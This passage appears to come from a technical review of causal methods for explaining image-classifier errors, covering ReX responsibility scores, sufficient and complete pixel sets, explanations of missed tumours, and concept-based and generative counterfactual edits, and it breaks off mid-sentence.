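The pixels ReX returns are certain to produce the original label under the mask it used, because ReX checks this before it stops. Some of them may be unnecessary, however. The ranking also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible regions, which could be false if an important pixel sits among unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues report not seeing this in practice, but accept that it can happen, especially in adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier. An investigator who suspects tampering therefore has less reason to trust the ranking.

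### One split of the husky photograph

Suppose ReX's first split happens to divide the husky photograph into snow, ears, muzzle and collar, all equal in size. The two-label classifier labels five of the 14 new images "wolf": snow with ears, snow with muzzle, snow with ears and collar, snow with muzzle and collar, and snow with ears and muzzle.

| Region | Image in which masking it changes the label | k | ReX score, 1/(k+1) | Sufficient responsibility |
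|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (S) | The full photograph | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ears (E) | The photograph with the muzzle masked | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Muzzle (M) | The photograph with the ears masked | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Collar (C) | None | – | 0 | 0 |

If ReX stopped splitting here, it would uncover the snow first, and the classifier would return "husky". The ears and muzzle are tied for second place, and uncovering either one next would change the label to "wolf", so ReX would return either {S, E} or {S, M}. Both are correct minimal sufficient sets, but someone shown only the snow and ears could not tell that the snow is indispensable while the muzzle could replace the ears. The scores contain that information, so an investigator should keep them along with the extracted set.

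The assumption of equal sizes matters because ReX divides each region's score among its pixels. If the snow covers 60 percent of the photograph and the ears and muzzle cover 10 percent each, a snow pixel gets a third of the score of an ear pixel. ReX then uncovers the ears and muzzle before the snow and returns all three, a set that is sufficient but not minimal. Further splits can reduce this problem by narrowing a large region to the part that matters.

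The last column of the table uses the 2026 definition from Chockler and colleagues. A region's sufficient responsibility is 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. Both minimal sufficient sets for "wolf", {S, E} and {S, M}, contain the snow, so the label requires it. But the snow gets 1/2, the same as the ears and muzzle, because the measure depends on set size, not on how many sets contain a region.

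The two columns differ because their scores start from different images. The score 1/(k+1), defined in the 2021 paper, starts from the full photograph and reflects how much else must change before masking a region changes the label. Sufficient responsibility starts from a completely masked image, which normally does not get the label. Chockler and colleagues prove that the masking of a minimal sufficient set is an actual cause of the label's absence in that image. Someone investigating an error usually wants to know about the full photograph, so 1/(k+1) is the more useful score.

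The 2026 paper treats ReX's scores as approximations of sufficient responsibility, even though step 3 uses the older formula. In one example, the label requires two of the four regions together, and the paper gives each a responsibility of 0.5. Under the formula in step 3, each would score 1, because masking either one changes the label.

### Complete sets and confidence

Kelly and Chockler extend ReX to look for sets that are both sufficient, meaning they produce the label on their own, and necessary, meaning that masking them removes it. They call such a set complete if no smaller part of it is both sufficient and necessary. In the husky example, {S} is necessary but not sufficient. The complete sets are {S, E} and {S, M}, since each produces "wolf" on its own and masking either one changes the label to "husky".

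To find an approximately complete set, the program starts with the original image and a fully masked copy. It takes the pixels in order of responsibility, masking each one in the original and uncovering it in the copy. It stops when the copy has gained the original label and the original image has lost it. Kelly and Chockler call the original image's new label the inverse classification.

This procedure explains the label but doesn't check what would correct it. In the three-label version of the example, masking {S, E} leaves the muzzle and collar visible, so the classifier returns "malamute". An investigator who knows the correct label could require the second image to get "husky" instead. But changing only that condition would work badly. The collar has a responsibility of 0 for "wolf", so the program would mask the snow, ears and muzzle first, and the label would become "husky" only after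 it masked the collar too.

The ranking must also change. If a copy passes whenever its label is anything except "husky", the scores are the responsibilities calculated earlier for "not husky", which are highest for the snow and collar. Masking those two regions gives "husky", so the program finds the correction {S, C}.

Kelly and Chockler also let the user require a minimum confidence. The user chooses δ, and the uncovered pixels must produce the same label with a confidence of at least δ · c, where c is the classifier's confidence on the original image. If the classifier returned "wolf" with confidence 0.9 and a system acts when confidence is 0.8 or above, then with δ = 0.89 the method finds pixels that would have been enough to trigger the action.

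A complete set may produce a higher or lower confidence than the whole image. The program can then add more pixels, which Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels, until the two confidences match, to four decimal places by default. It adds pixels with high responsibility if the confidence is too low, and pixels with little or no responsibility if it is too high.

The washbasin photograph described earlier needed the second kind. ResNet-50 gave the complete set a confidence of about 0.76, higher than for the whole image. Masking the complete set changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, although the network labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone. Pixels that produce a label by themselves can therefore lower the network's confidence in it when combined with others.

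Across three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets covered about 4 percent of the image on average, but matching the original confidence required about 53 percent. An investigator who needs to explain the exact confidence will often have to point to about half the image, which is too large an area to identify a specific cause.

### Adding pixels can change the label

A sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the image becomes visible. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, described earlier, adding just 10 pixels (according to the figure's caption) or 20 (according to the main text) to the small sufficient set changed its label to "eft".

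If a classifier is not monotonic, a sufficient set may have little to do with the label of the full image. Suppose the two-label husky classifier also returns "wolf" for an image of the collar alone against a black background. The collar is then a minimal sufficient set, but masking it in the full photograph does not change the label, and neither of the minimal necessary sets, {S} and {E, M}, contains it.

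The three definitions of responsibility disagree about this collar:

| Definition | Collar's responsibility for "wolf" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient responsibility (2026) | 1 | The collar alone is a sufficient set |
| The formula in step 3 of ReX | 1/4 | Masking the collar matters once the other three regions are masked |
| The 2021 definition | 0 | The other masked regions must not affect the label, and masking the snow does |

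Sufficient responsibility ranks the collar above the snow, which gets 1/2, even though the collar did not contribute to the error on the full photograph. The 2021 definition handles this case best. ReX's formula still ranks the collar last, so ReX would again extract {S, E} or {S, M}. Requiring a complete set also excludes the collar alone, because masking the collar does not remove the label.

Kelly and Chockler also consider a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which a set of pixels must produce the label whichever other pixels are visible. The collar fails this test, as does the small ladybug set. Kelly and Chockler prove that any set that passes the test overlaps every necessary set, even if the classifier is not monotonic. An investigator cannot check every combination of other pixels in a real image, but can check some. The simplest check is to mask the suspected pixels in the original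 photograph and see whether the label changes.

### An error taken apart

Kelly and Chockler apply the whole procedure to a real error, the "ox" photograph mentioned earlier. MobileNet, a small network, wrongly labelled this Pascal VOC image "ox" with a confidence of 0.29. Given only the sufficient set, the network still answered "ox", with a confidence of 0.18. Given the complete set, its confidence was slightly higher than for the whole photograph. When the program masked the complete set, the network labelled the remainder "moped", with a confidence of 0.13. It labelled the adjustment pixels "picket fence".

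This image's original and inverse labels were further apart in ImageNet's category hierarchy than those of any other Pascal VOC image Kelly and Chockler tested with MobileNet. They suggest that the original misclassification may explain the unusual result. None of the reported confidences is above 0.3, which is consistent with the network having several weak candidate labels. If so, masking the "ox" pixels let another weak candidate become the top label.

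Kelly and Chockler do not name the correct label, so a reader cannot tell whether "moped" was right. Even if it was, a confidence of 0.13 would be weak evidence that the network had recognised a moped once the "ox" pixels were masked. Comparing the correct label's confidence before and after masking would be more informative. A substantial rise would mean the masked pixels had been suppressing the correct label, while little change would mean masking had mainly weakened the wrong one.

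One example also doesn't show how often errors break up this way. Inverse labels are usually close to the original ones, as with the two monkeys described earlier. A distant inverse label might also occur for some correct classifications.

### Several sufficient sets and "the cause"

By default, ReX returns one sufficient set, but an image may have many. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* proves that an image with n pixels can have as many as "n choose n/2" (with n/2 rounded down). A classifier that only checks whether at least half of the pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green image with an even number of pixels, because any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set.

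The same paper introduces MULTEX, which searches ReX's map of scores for more sets. It places a circle on the image and masks everything outside it. If the original label does not return, MULTEX first enlarges the circle and then moves it towards areas with higher average scores. Once the label returns, it removes the unnecessary pixels inside the circle. After several such searches, it keeps as many sets as it can without exceeding the overlap the user allows.

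*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* reports tests of a ResNet-50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs. The results imply that 91.5 percent of the images have two or more sets of pixels that don't overlap and that each produce the right label on their own. The most common number of sets was three. When each set had to reach at least 90 percent of the original confidence, the share of images with two or more fell to 48 percent, so many of the additional sets produce the right label with less confidence than the full image does.

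Suppose that two separate patches, A and B, are each sufficient for a wrong label, and that the classifier is monotonic. Masking either patch leaves the other visible, so the label stays. Removing the label requires masking at least part of both. Neither patch is therefore a but-for cause of the error, just as neither lightning nor a match is a but-for cause of a forest fire that either would have started alone. An investigator can say that A was enough to produce the label, but not that masking A would have prevented the error.

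An investigator who finds only A could report it as the cause without testing what happens when it is masked, or could mask it, see no change and conclude that it was irrelevant. Finding more sufficient sets first prevents both mistakes. If the sets share a region, as {S, E} and {S, M} share the snow, the investigator should mask that region and run the classifier again. Masking a region that every sufficient set contains is certain to remove the label if the classifier is monotonic. For other classifiers, such a region is a good candidate, but masking it may not remove the label.

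Extra sets can also reveal a problem that might not show up in a single set. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient sets contained part of the racket, and each gave a confidence of about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. The third set suggests that the network might return "racket" for a player without one, though confirming that would require testing it on photographs of such players.

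### What the size of a set can signal

The size of the sufficient set might help detect errors if wrong labels usually needed more pixels than correct ones. Kelly and colleagues found larger average sets for wrong labels in all 15 of their networks.

After allowing for differences between the networks, Kelly and colleagues estimate the increase at 2.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.4. Judging by their table of averages, they mean percentage points of image area. In a simple average across the 15 networks, the sets cover 12.2 percent of the image for correct labels and 14.7 percent for wrong ones, an increase of 2.5 points, or about a fifth. On a smaller sample from Caltech-256, another photograph collection, the estimated increase was 3.3 percent.

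The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between networks. The average set size for correct labels ranged from 4.8 percent of the image for one ConvNext network to 24.6 percent for Inception-ResNet V2. Set size is therefore informative only when compared with other results from the same classifier, using the same masking value.

Kelly and colleagues suggest an additional check, which is to compare the set size of each new result with the sizes previously seen for correct and incorrect labels. They report averages but not how many errors this check would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The false alarms could outnumber the errors caught. The networks got about 14 percent of the labelled images wrong, or 68 out of 500. Suppose, for illustration, that a size limit flagged 30 percent of the wrong labels and 20 percent of the correct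 ones. It would flag about 20 errors and 86 correct results, so fewer than one in five flagged images would be an error.

Some of the apparent errors may also have been correct predictions. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet's reference labels are noisy, and Guo's figures show that mistakes in those labels are concentrated among apparent errors. Such mistakes would put correct predictions in the "wrong" group and could make the real difference look smaller. Cluttered or ambiguous photographs might also both require larger sets and produce more errors. In that case, a large set would indicate a difficult image but would not identify what caused the error.

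The position of a sufficient set is also a poor guide to whether the label is right. For one photograph with the reference label "home theater", an EVA network returned that label and a ConvNext network returned "television", which counted as wrong. The two networks' sufficient sets were very similar in size and position.

Another photograph had the reference label "grey fox", but the best network of each type labelled it "hyena". The sufficient sets lay around the middle and rear of the body. None contained the tail, whose black stripe and black tip help people recognise the species. Kelly and colleagues use the example to show that networks often rely on different features from people. They may be right, but the missing tail is weak evidence, because the sets were sufficient for "hyena" and we would not expect a fox's tail to support that label. The networks might have ignored the tail,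 or other features might have outweighed it. Masking the tail and measuring the change in the "grey fox" score would help distinguish these possibilities.

The low overlap between different networks' sets also has more than one possible explanation. In the most extreme example, a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the networks' sets had any pixels in common. The networks may have relied on different parts of the image, but ReX reported only the highest-ranked set for each network, and most images have several. The same two patches could each be sufficient for both networks but ranked in opposite orders, which would give an overlap of 0. To tell whether the networks differ, one can show each network the other's set and see which label it returns.

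An unusually large pixel set for an individual error is a reason to examine the image more closely, but a small set does not mean the label can be trusted. ResNet-50's sets for correct labels can be tiny, but the networks with the smallest average sets still mislabeled about one image in ten.

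## Explaining why a classifier missed something

The wrong labels discussed so far name something the classifier supposedly found, such as a wolf or an ox. In a false negative, the classifier misses something that is present, such as when it returns "no tumour" for a brain scan that contains one. Masking methods look for the pixels that produced a label, and the label "no tumour" may have no such pixels.

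### Why masking usually finds nothing

Masking part of the scan usually leaves the label at "no tumour", because a flat patch rarely looks like a tumour. A completely masked scan normally gets "no tumour" too, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. There is usually no necessary set, since no choice of masked pixels changes the label. ReX would stop after its first split, because every combination of regions would keep the label and all four regions would score 0.

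There are two exceptions. If tumours look bright in these scans, a white mask may itself resemble a tumour and change the label, but this wouldn't explain the miss. The second exception is more useful. If masking a metal clip elsewhere in the scan changes the label to "tumour", and several different masks have the same effect, the clip passes the correction test and is a but-for cause of the miss. Masking is therefore worth trying on a false negative, even though it will often find nothing.

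Saliency maps, which score each pixel by its supposed importance for the label, can be equally unhelpful. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes two methods that produce a map even when a network detects no nodule. Both highlighted only the edges of the image, whether the network had missed a nodule or the patient was healthy, so the maps could not explain the misses.

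A network that misses a lesion may still have detected it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) examines 22 tissue slides that were labelled as cancer but that a model called benign. Attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave to each part of a slide, highlighted the suspicious areas. Attention weights are not a causal test, but they suggest that the model may have detected the suspicious tissue without scoring it high enough to classify the slide as cancer. The reference labels were also doubtful. After extra staining, the pathologists agreed that most of the slides still did not meet the criteria for a definite cancer diagnosis.

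An investigator can test whether a classifier responded to a lesion it missed by removing the lesion from the image and comparing the "tumour" scores before and after. The scores are compared because the predicted label will probably stay the same. If the score falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the classifier responded to the lesion, but not strongly enough. If it stays at 0.4, the lesion contributed little or nothing to the score. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a suitable edit, in which an image generator replaces only the annotated lesion with healthy tissue. The paper uses the edited mammograms to train classifiers, which then detected more cancers, but the same edit could be used for this test.

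### What an explanation of absence should cover

Chockler and Halpern argue that "no tumour" does not need a new theory of explanation. They apply Halpern's existing definition, treating each possible image as a context. A set of pixels X with values x explains an output with goodness (α, β) if no smaller part of X would do and two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** if one takes a random image and sets X to x, the classifier gives that output with probability at least β.
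- **Necessity:** among images that already have X = x and that output, the probability is at least α that some pixel in X is part of an actual cause of the output. For "no tumour", this means that changing the pixel, perhaps along with others, would produce "tumour".

Tumours are rare, so almost every scan from the general population gets "no tumour". Setting one arbitrary pixel to its value in a healthy scan will therefore almost always leave that label in place, which makes β high. If the same pixel helped produce "tumour" in another patient's scan, changing it and its neighbours would typically produce "tumour" here, so α is high too. The single pixel meets the definition, but nobody would accept it as a reason to believe there is no tumour.

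To deal with this, Chockler and Halpern take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and require α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation must then include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there improbable.

Some invented figures show the effect on β. Suppose that 40 percent of suspected patients have a tumour: 20 percent at site A, 12 percent at site B, 6 percent at site C and 2 percent elsewhere. In the general population, 0.4 percent have a tumour, divided among the sites in the same proportions. Assume that the classifier is accurate, that nobody has more than one tumour, and that giving a site healthy pixel values removes any tumour there.

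| Pixels set to healthy values | β, suspected patients | β, general population |
|---|---|---|
| One arbitrary pixel | about 0.60 | about 0.996 |
| Site A | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Sites A and B | 0.92 | 0.9992 |
| Sites A, B and C | 0.98 | 0.9998 |

For suspected patients, the explanation must cover all three sites if the required β is 0.95, but only A and B if it is 0.90. Chockler and Halpern suggest lowering β when a user wants only the most suspicious regions. Another option is to consider only images in which all other regions have a neutral colour.

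They compare the result to a radiologist's explanation of a negative scan to a colleague. The radiologist points to the most suspicious places, says why the tissue there cannot be part of a tumour, and may add what would have to look different if there were one. The first reason corresponds to sufficiency and the second to necessity.

If doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, the explanation can be simpler: a "net" of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced so closely that no tumour could fit between them. For instance, if every tumour covers at least a 10-by-10-pixel square, a net with a pixel every 8 rows and columns would have at least one pixel inside any tumour. In a 224-by-224 image, this net has 784 pixels, or 1.6 percent of the image.

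All these explanations depend on medical knowledge that is not in the scan, such as where tumours occur, how often and at what size. According to Chockler and Halpern, the tools available in 2024 could not explain absences for a related reason. Those tools depend on a ranking of pixels, and there is no obvious ranking when a brain tumour can appear anywhere.

Their argument concerns scans that really are negative. If the explanation for a missed tumour at site B includes B, the investigator would learn that the pixel values there contributed to the classifier's negative result. The investigator would then know where the mistake occurred, but not whether the lesion was too faint, too small or in an unusual position. If the tumour was somewhere unlikely, the explanation might not include the site.

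### Pertinent negatives

An older approach is to find what would have to be added to the image to change the label. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls these additions pertinent negatives, a term from medicine for factors whose absence is necessary for a conclusion. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu, so these two symptoms are pertinent negatives. In an image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would change the classifier's label to "5".

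To find a pertinent negative for an image x₀, the method searches for the addition δ that minimises

c · f(x₀, δ) + λ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term falls as another label's score rises relative to the original label's, until the other label leads by a chosen margin. The second and third terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so this term penalises unrealistic results. The constants c, λ and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

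This works well for digits because a black pixel means there is no ink, but a medical scan has no equally clear value for "nothing here". For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as blank. In a brain scan, that might be the black background around the head, so a lesion darker than the surrounding tissue would count as something removed, not added. The name can also mislead when a classifier misses a tumour, because the tumour is present and only evidence in a form the classifier responds to is missing.

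### A precomputed template

*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) turns the theory of absence into an algorithm, implemented in a tool called nito. Like ReX, nito needs only the classifier's outputs, and according to ReX's documentation, the algorithm uses explanations that ReX produces. It does most of its computation in advance, building an explanation template from the model and a dataset. For a new scan, it only projects the template onto the image. The researchers tested nito on several datasets of solid tumours.

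Preparing the template in advance makes nito practical for routine use but limits how well it can explain a single missed tumour. Because the template reflects how the classifier treats the whole dataset, it is better at showing where and how tumours would normally appear to the classifier than what was unusual about the missed one.

### The smallest change that triggers detection

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, work with the individual scan. They edit an image that the classifier calls negative until it becomes positive, changing as little as possible. Many other methods make such edits with an image generator, and the result may then reflect the generator's habits as well as the classifier's. This method avoids a generator by reusing pixel values from images in which the classifier did detect disease:

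1. ReX finds the pixels responsible for the label in each positive training image. These can be minimal sufficient sets or the complete sets that Kelly and Chockler defined.
2. For a negative image, the program finds the most similar positive image and lists the pixel values in its explanation.
3. It places a small rectangle on the negative image, by default where the explanation lay in the positive one. A clinician can choose another location.
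4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier again.
5. If the label stays negative, it takes larger steps, up to a distance limit. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.
6. When the label changes, it smooths the edges of the edited area.

The edit is only approximately minimal. The program tries every permitted step in a small rectangle before enlarging it, so it can miss a fainter change over a wider area. The published pseudocode also smooths the image after the classifier's last run, so a user should check that the smoothed image is still classified as positive.

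The researchers tested the method on two existing classifiers. The table gives the results for the version that uses complete sets, which did best when only small changes were allowed. An edit counted as a success if it changed the label and stayed within the distance limit. The four distance measures included LPIPS, which approximates human judgments of similarity, and SSIM, which compares image structure.

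| | Brain MRI | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 3,929 slices from 110 patients with low-grade brain tumours | 1,250 images |
| Classifier | A ResNet50 | A VGG-based network with attention |
| Images classified as negative | 560 | 277 |
| Successful edits | 85% | 67% |
| Distance limit (LPIPS) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Distance limit (1 − SSIM) | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Two generative methods also changed many labels, but they usually altered the images much more than the new method did. On the skin images, both changed more labels than the new method when larger changes were allowed, and so did pasting in the explanation from the most similar positive image. In the examples shown, pasting replaced the entire lesion, which reveals little about why the classifier labeled the original benign.

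The success rates do not show how well the method explains missed tumours, because Kelly and colleagues do not report false negatives separately. The 560 brain images and 277 skin images include both true and false negatives, since a clinician using the tool would not yet know which was which. A successful edit also means something different in each group. Making the classifier report a tumour corrects the label on a scan with a missed tumour, but on a scan of a healthy brain it creates an error and perhaps exposes a weakness in the classifier.

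With only two labels, any edit that changes the label of a false negative also corrects it, so an edit may pass the correction test by adding a false sign of disease away from the missed tumour. By default, the rectangle's position comes from a different patient, so it may not overlap the tumour. Someone investigating a miss should therefore place the rectangle on the tumour itself.

### Finding what suppressed detection

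A minimal edit shows one change that would have been enough for the classifier to detect a tumour. It doesn't establish which feature of the real lesion, or of its surroundings, prevented detection. Suppose a classifier scores each bright patch by its contrast with the surrounding tissue, minus 10 if the patch is near the skull, and returns "tumour" if any patch scores at least 30. A real tumour near the skull has a contrast of 35, so it scores 25 and the classifier misses it.

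| Change to the scan | Highest score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | no tumour |
| Increase the lesion's contrast by 5 | 30 | tumour |
| Move the lesion, otherwise unchanged, away from the skull | 35 | tumour |
| Add a patch with contrast 30 away from the skull | 30 | tumour |
| Double the lesion's width | 25 | no tumour |
| Replace the lesion with healthy tissue | 0 | no tumour |

A search that only changes pixel values at the lesion would find the change in the second row, which suggests that the lesion was too faint. But the classifier would have detected the same lesion almost anywhere else in the brain, so the lesion's position was also a but-for cause. Its size was not a but-for cause, at least for this change in size. Adding the patch corrects the label but reveals nothing about the lesion.

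As with the husky, the causal test alone cannot determine which feature to blame, because contrast and position each have responsibility 1 here. If radiologists expect a classifier to detect a lesion of this contrast wherever it lies, they would blame the classifier's treatment of lesions near the skull.

Existing records can suggest which properties to test. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) describes 30 patients in whom a model missed liver metastases, tumours that had spread from bowel cancer. Of their 49 lesions, 47 percent were smaller than 1 cm³, so size is a plausible cause. But six of the patients had at least one lesion larger than 10 cm³, so small size is unlikely to explain every miss. The model labelled these patients "Other", a class that included non-metastasis cases as well as negative scans, so it may have detected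 some of the lesions but misclassified them.

To test whether size contributed to the miss in one of these scans, an investigator could enlarge the lesion in steps, keeping its contrast and position the same, and record the score each time. Contrast and position need separate series of edits. Moving a lesion means filling the space it leaves and pasting it elsewhere, and either edit could affect the classifier. The investigator can check for this with two controls. Cutting out the lesion and pasting it back in its original place should leave the label at "no tumour", and pasting a piece of healthy tissue of the same shape at the new position should not produce "tumour". If both controls give these results and the classifier detects the moved lesion, the original position helped cause the miss.

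## Testing whether a named property caused the error

Masking the snowy part of the husky photograph removes its brightness, colour and texture together, so it can't show which of them made the classifier return "wolf". To separate them, an investigator has to change one property, keep the others fixed and run the classifier again. This is harder than masking because it requires an image, or a set of the network's internal values, that differs from the original only in that property.

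### Measuring the effect of one property

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, expressed the idea as a formula. Let C be a property that is present (1) or absent (0), I an image, and f(I) the classifier's score for some label. The causal concept effect of C is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means putting the property into the scene and leaving everything else unchanged. If adding snow to a set of scenes raises the average "wolf" score from 0.3 to 0.7, the causal concept effect of snow on that score is 0.4.

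Comparing photographs with and without snow would give a different number, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The snowy ones may contain more wolves, for example. Goyal and colleagues demonstrate the problem with images of a single red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. They trained a network to report the orientation, using data in which 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour anyway. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the effect of colour was 0. But TCAV, an older tool that measures whether moving a network's internal values towards a property raises a label's score, gave colour the maximum importance of 1.0.

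A classifier scores every label, so an investigator can calculate a property's effect on the correct label's score. But a property may raise that score without raising it enough to correct the label. A property's average effect across photographs can also differ from its effect in one photograph. If snow raises the "wolf" score for some huskies and lowers it for others, its average effect may be 0 even though it caused the error under investigation.

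Goyal and colleagues measure a property's effect on single images, or on a chosen set such as the misclassified ones, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The network takes the property as a separate input, so they can encode an image, rebuild it with the property's value flipped, and compare the classifier's scores for the original and the rebuilt version. In one case, a classifier had learned to tell women from men using photographs in which 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a "woman" score of 0.88 and the version without glasses a score of 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

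The same network can also generate both images from scratch, one with the property and one without. This gives the average effect of the property, but not its effect for a particular photograph. The table compares the two methods with the true effect, which Goyal and colleagues could calculate for datasets they built. For the bathroom dataset, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers.

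| Training data | True effect | Both images generated | Existing image edited | Comparison without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars red | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 99% of horizontal and 50% of vertical bars red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

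Someone investigating a single error needs to edit an existing image, but this was the less accurate method here. Its estimates were about half the true effect in two of the rows and almost zero in the third. On a set of coloured digits, both methods came within about 0.005 of the true effect. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because image generators have improved greatly since 2019, but the definition still applies because it does not depend on the generator.

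### Searching for the property that would correct the label

The causal concept effect requires an investigator to name a suspect first. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead search a long list of properties for those that would have corrected the error. The procedure needs access to the network's internal values:

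1. Make a list of properties. Theirs had 170, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each, collect 100 images that have the property and 100 that don't.
2. Pass these images through the network and record the values in its second-to-last layer. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction from "absent" to "present" becomes the property's vector. If the linear classifier is less than 70 percent accurate on new images, drop the property. This left 168.
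3. Take the internal values of the misclassified image, add a weighted mixture of the vectors, and adjust the weights to favour the correct label.

The third step looks for the weights w that minimise

L(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂, with w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max

Here b(x) is the network's internal values for the image, C is the list of vectors, and t is the rest of the network, which turns internal values into scores. L is a penalty that falls as the score of the correct label y rises. The next two terms keep the weights w small and mostly zero, so that the explanation includes only a few properties. The limits on w prevent the search from adding a property that the image already has, removing one it lacks, or adding more of a property than any training image contained. A large positive weight on "stripes" for a misclassified zebra means more visible stripes would have helped the network classify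 it correctly.

Since y is the correct label, the search applies the correction test, though to internal values and not to an image.

Abid and colleagues tested whether the search finds true causes by training 20 networks with planted causes of error. Each network learned five kinds of animal, one of which appeared in training only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs only in snow. A network trained this way misclassified dogs without snow, so the correct explanation was the missing snow. On average, the planted property was among the search's top three properties for 95 percent of the misclassified images. The figure was 4 percent for a control network trained without the planted link and given the same images, and 2 percent for three properties chosen at random.

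Trying each vector separately, without the joint search, already reached 91 percent, so most of the success came from the vectors. Conditions in the main experiment were also favourable, because every training image of the affected animal had the planted property, and that property was always on the list. When Abid and colleagues took it off the list, the search returned properties that resembled it or often occurred with it. An investigator whose list omits the true cause may therefore get a plausible but wrong answer, with no warning that the cause is missing.

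The medical results are harder to interpret because nobody planted the causes of the errors. One network classified skin photographs into 114 conditions. Among its training images of allergic contact dermatitis, 259 showed the lightest skin tones and only 24 showed dark skin. For 23 of 24 dark-skinned patients whose dermatitis it misclassified, "dark skin type" was one of the three properties whose removal would have helped most. This fits the imbalance in the training data. But the network was right only 20 percent of the time overall, so it might have misclassified many of these images whatever the patient's skin tone.

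A more basic weakness is that the vectors can mix properties. Photographs with snow are usually brighter than those without it, so the "snow" vector probably contains some brightness too. Adding it to the internal values would then change both, and a person couldn't notice this because the method produces no edited picture to inspect.

### Editing the photograph itself

Generated counterfactual images avoid the last problem because people can look at them. StylEx, an early example, used the image generator StyleGAN2 to discover visual attributes that distinguish one label from another. *LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to alter a photograph's description, for instance from "a dog in snow" to "a dog on grass". A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then edits the photograph to match. The altered words record the intended change.

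*LANCE* stress-tests a classifier by finding edits that expose its weaknesses. Someone attributing an error would instead start with a misclassified photograph and look for an edit that makes the classifier label it correctly, as *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* did with the painted spoons.

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that such edits depend on a generator, and often a separate encoder, that don't take the classifier's decision boundaries into account. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's internal values to determine what to change.

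Before its final step, the classifier represents an image as a list of numbers, z. The scores of any two labels are equal along a flat boundary in the space of possible lists. Let d be the signed distance from z to the boundary between the current label and a target label, and n a vector of length 1 at right angles to that boundary. Mirror-CFE moves z along the line

z_k = z − 2k · d · n, for k from 0 to 1

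At k = 0.5 the point is on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of z on the other side. A separately trained decoder generates an image for each point, so the user can see how the photograph changes and when the label switches. With more than two labels, a third might score higher than both, as "malamute" did in the husky example. The program therefore searches for a nearby point where the two labels' scores are swapped and the other scores are unchanged.

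Mirror-CFE can target any label, so by default it shows only how to reach a different one. To examine an error, Chowdhury and colleagues set the true label as the target, so the procedure tests whether an edit corrects the error. In one example, the classifier had read a handwritten 4 as a 9, but read it as a 4 after the edit bent its top upwards. In another, the edit removed the checked pattern from a coat that the classifier had labelled "shirt"; the pattern is common among shirts in that dataset. Across four datasets, between 94 and 100 percent of edits reached their target labels, but Chowdhury and colleagues give no separate figure for errors.

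The coat example suggests but does not prove that the checks caused the error, because the decoder redraws the whole garment and may also have changed its outline or shading. An investigator could test this by removing only the checks from the original photograph.

Some edits also change the label without changing anything a person can see. Chowdhury and colleagues report this for several images drawn just after the label switched, including images of clothing and a blood cell. To detect such cases, they blur each edited image and check that it keeps its new label. But on the clothing and blood-cell datasets, 99 percent of the images drawn just after the switch passed this check, so passing it does not mean the change was visible.

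### Swapping the parts of an object

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, avoid image generators altogether. Their method is for labels that differ in small details, such as species of bird. It works on the network's feature map, a coarse grid of internal values in which each point summarises one area of the photograph:

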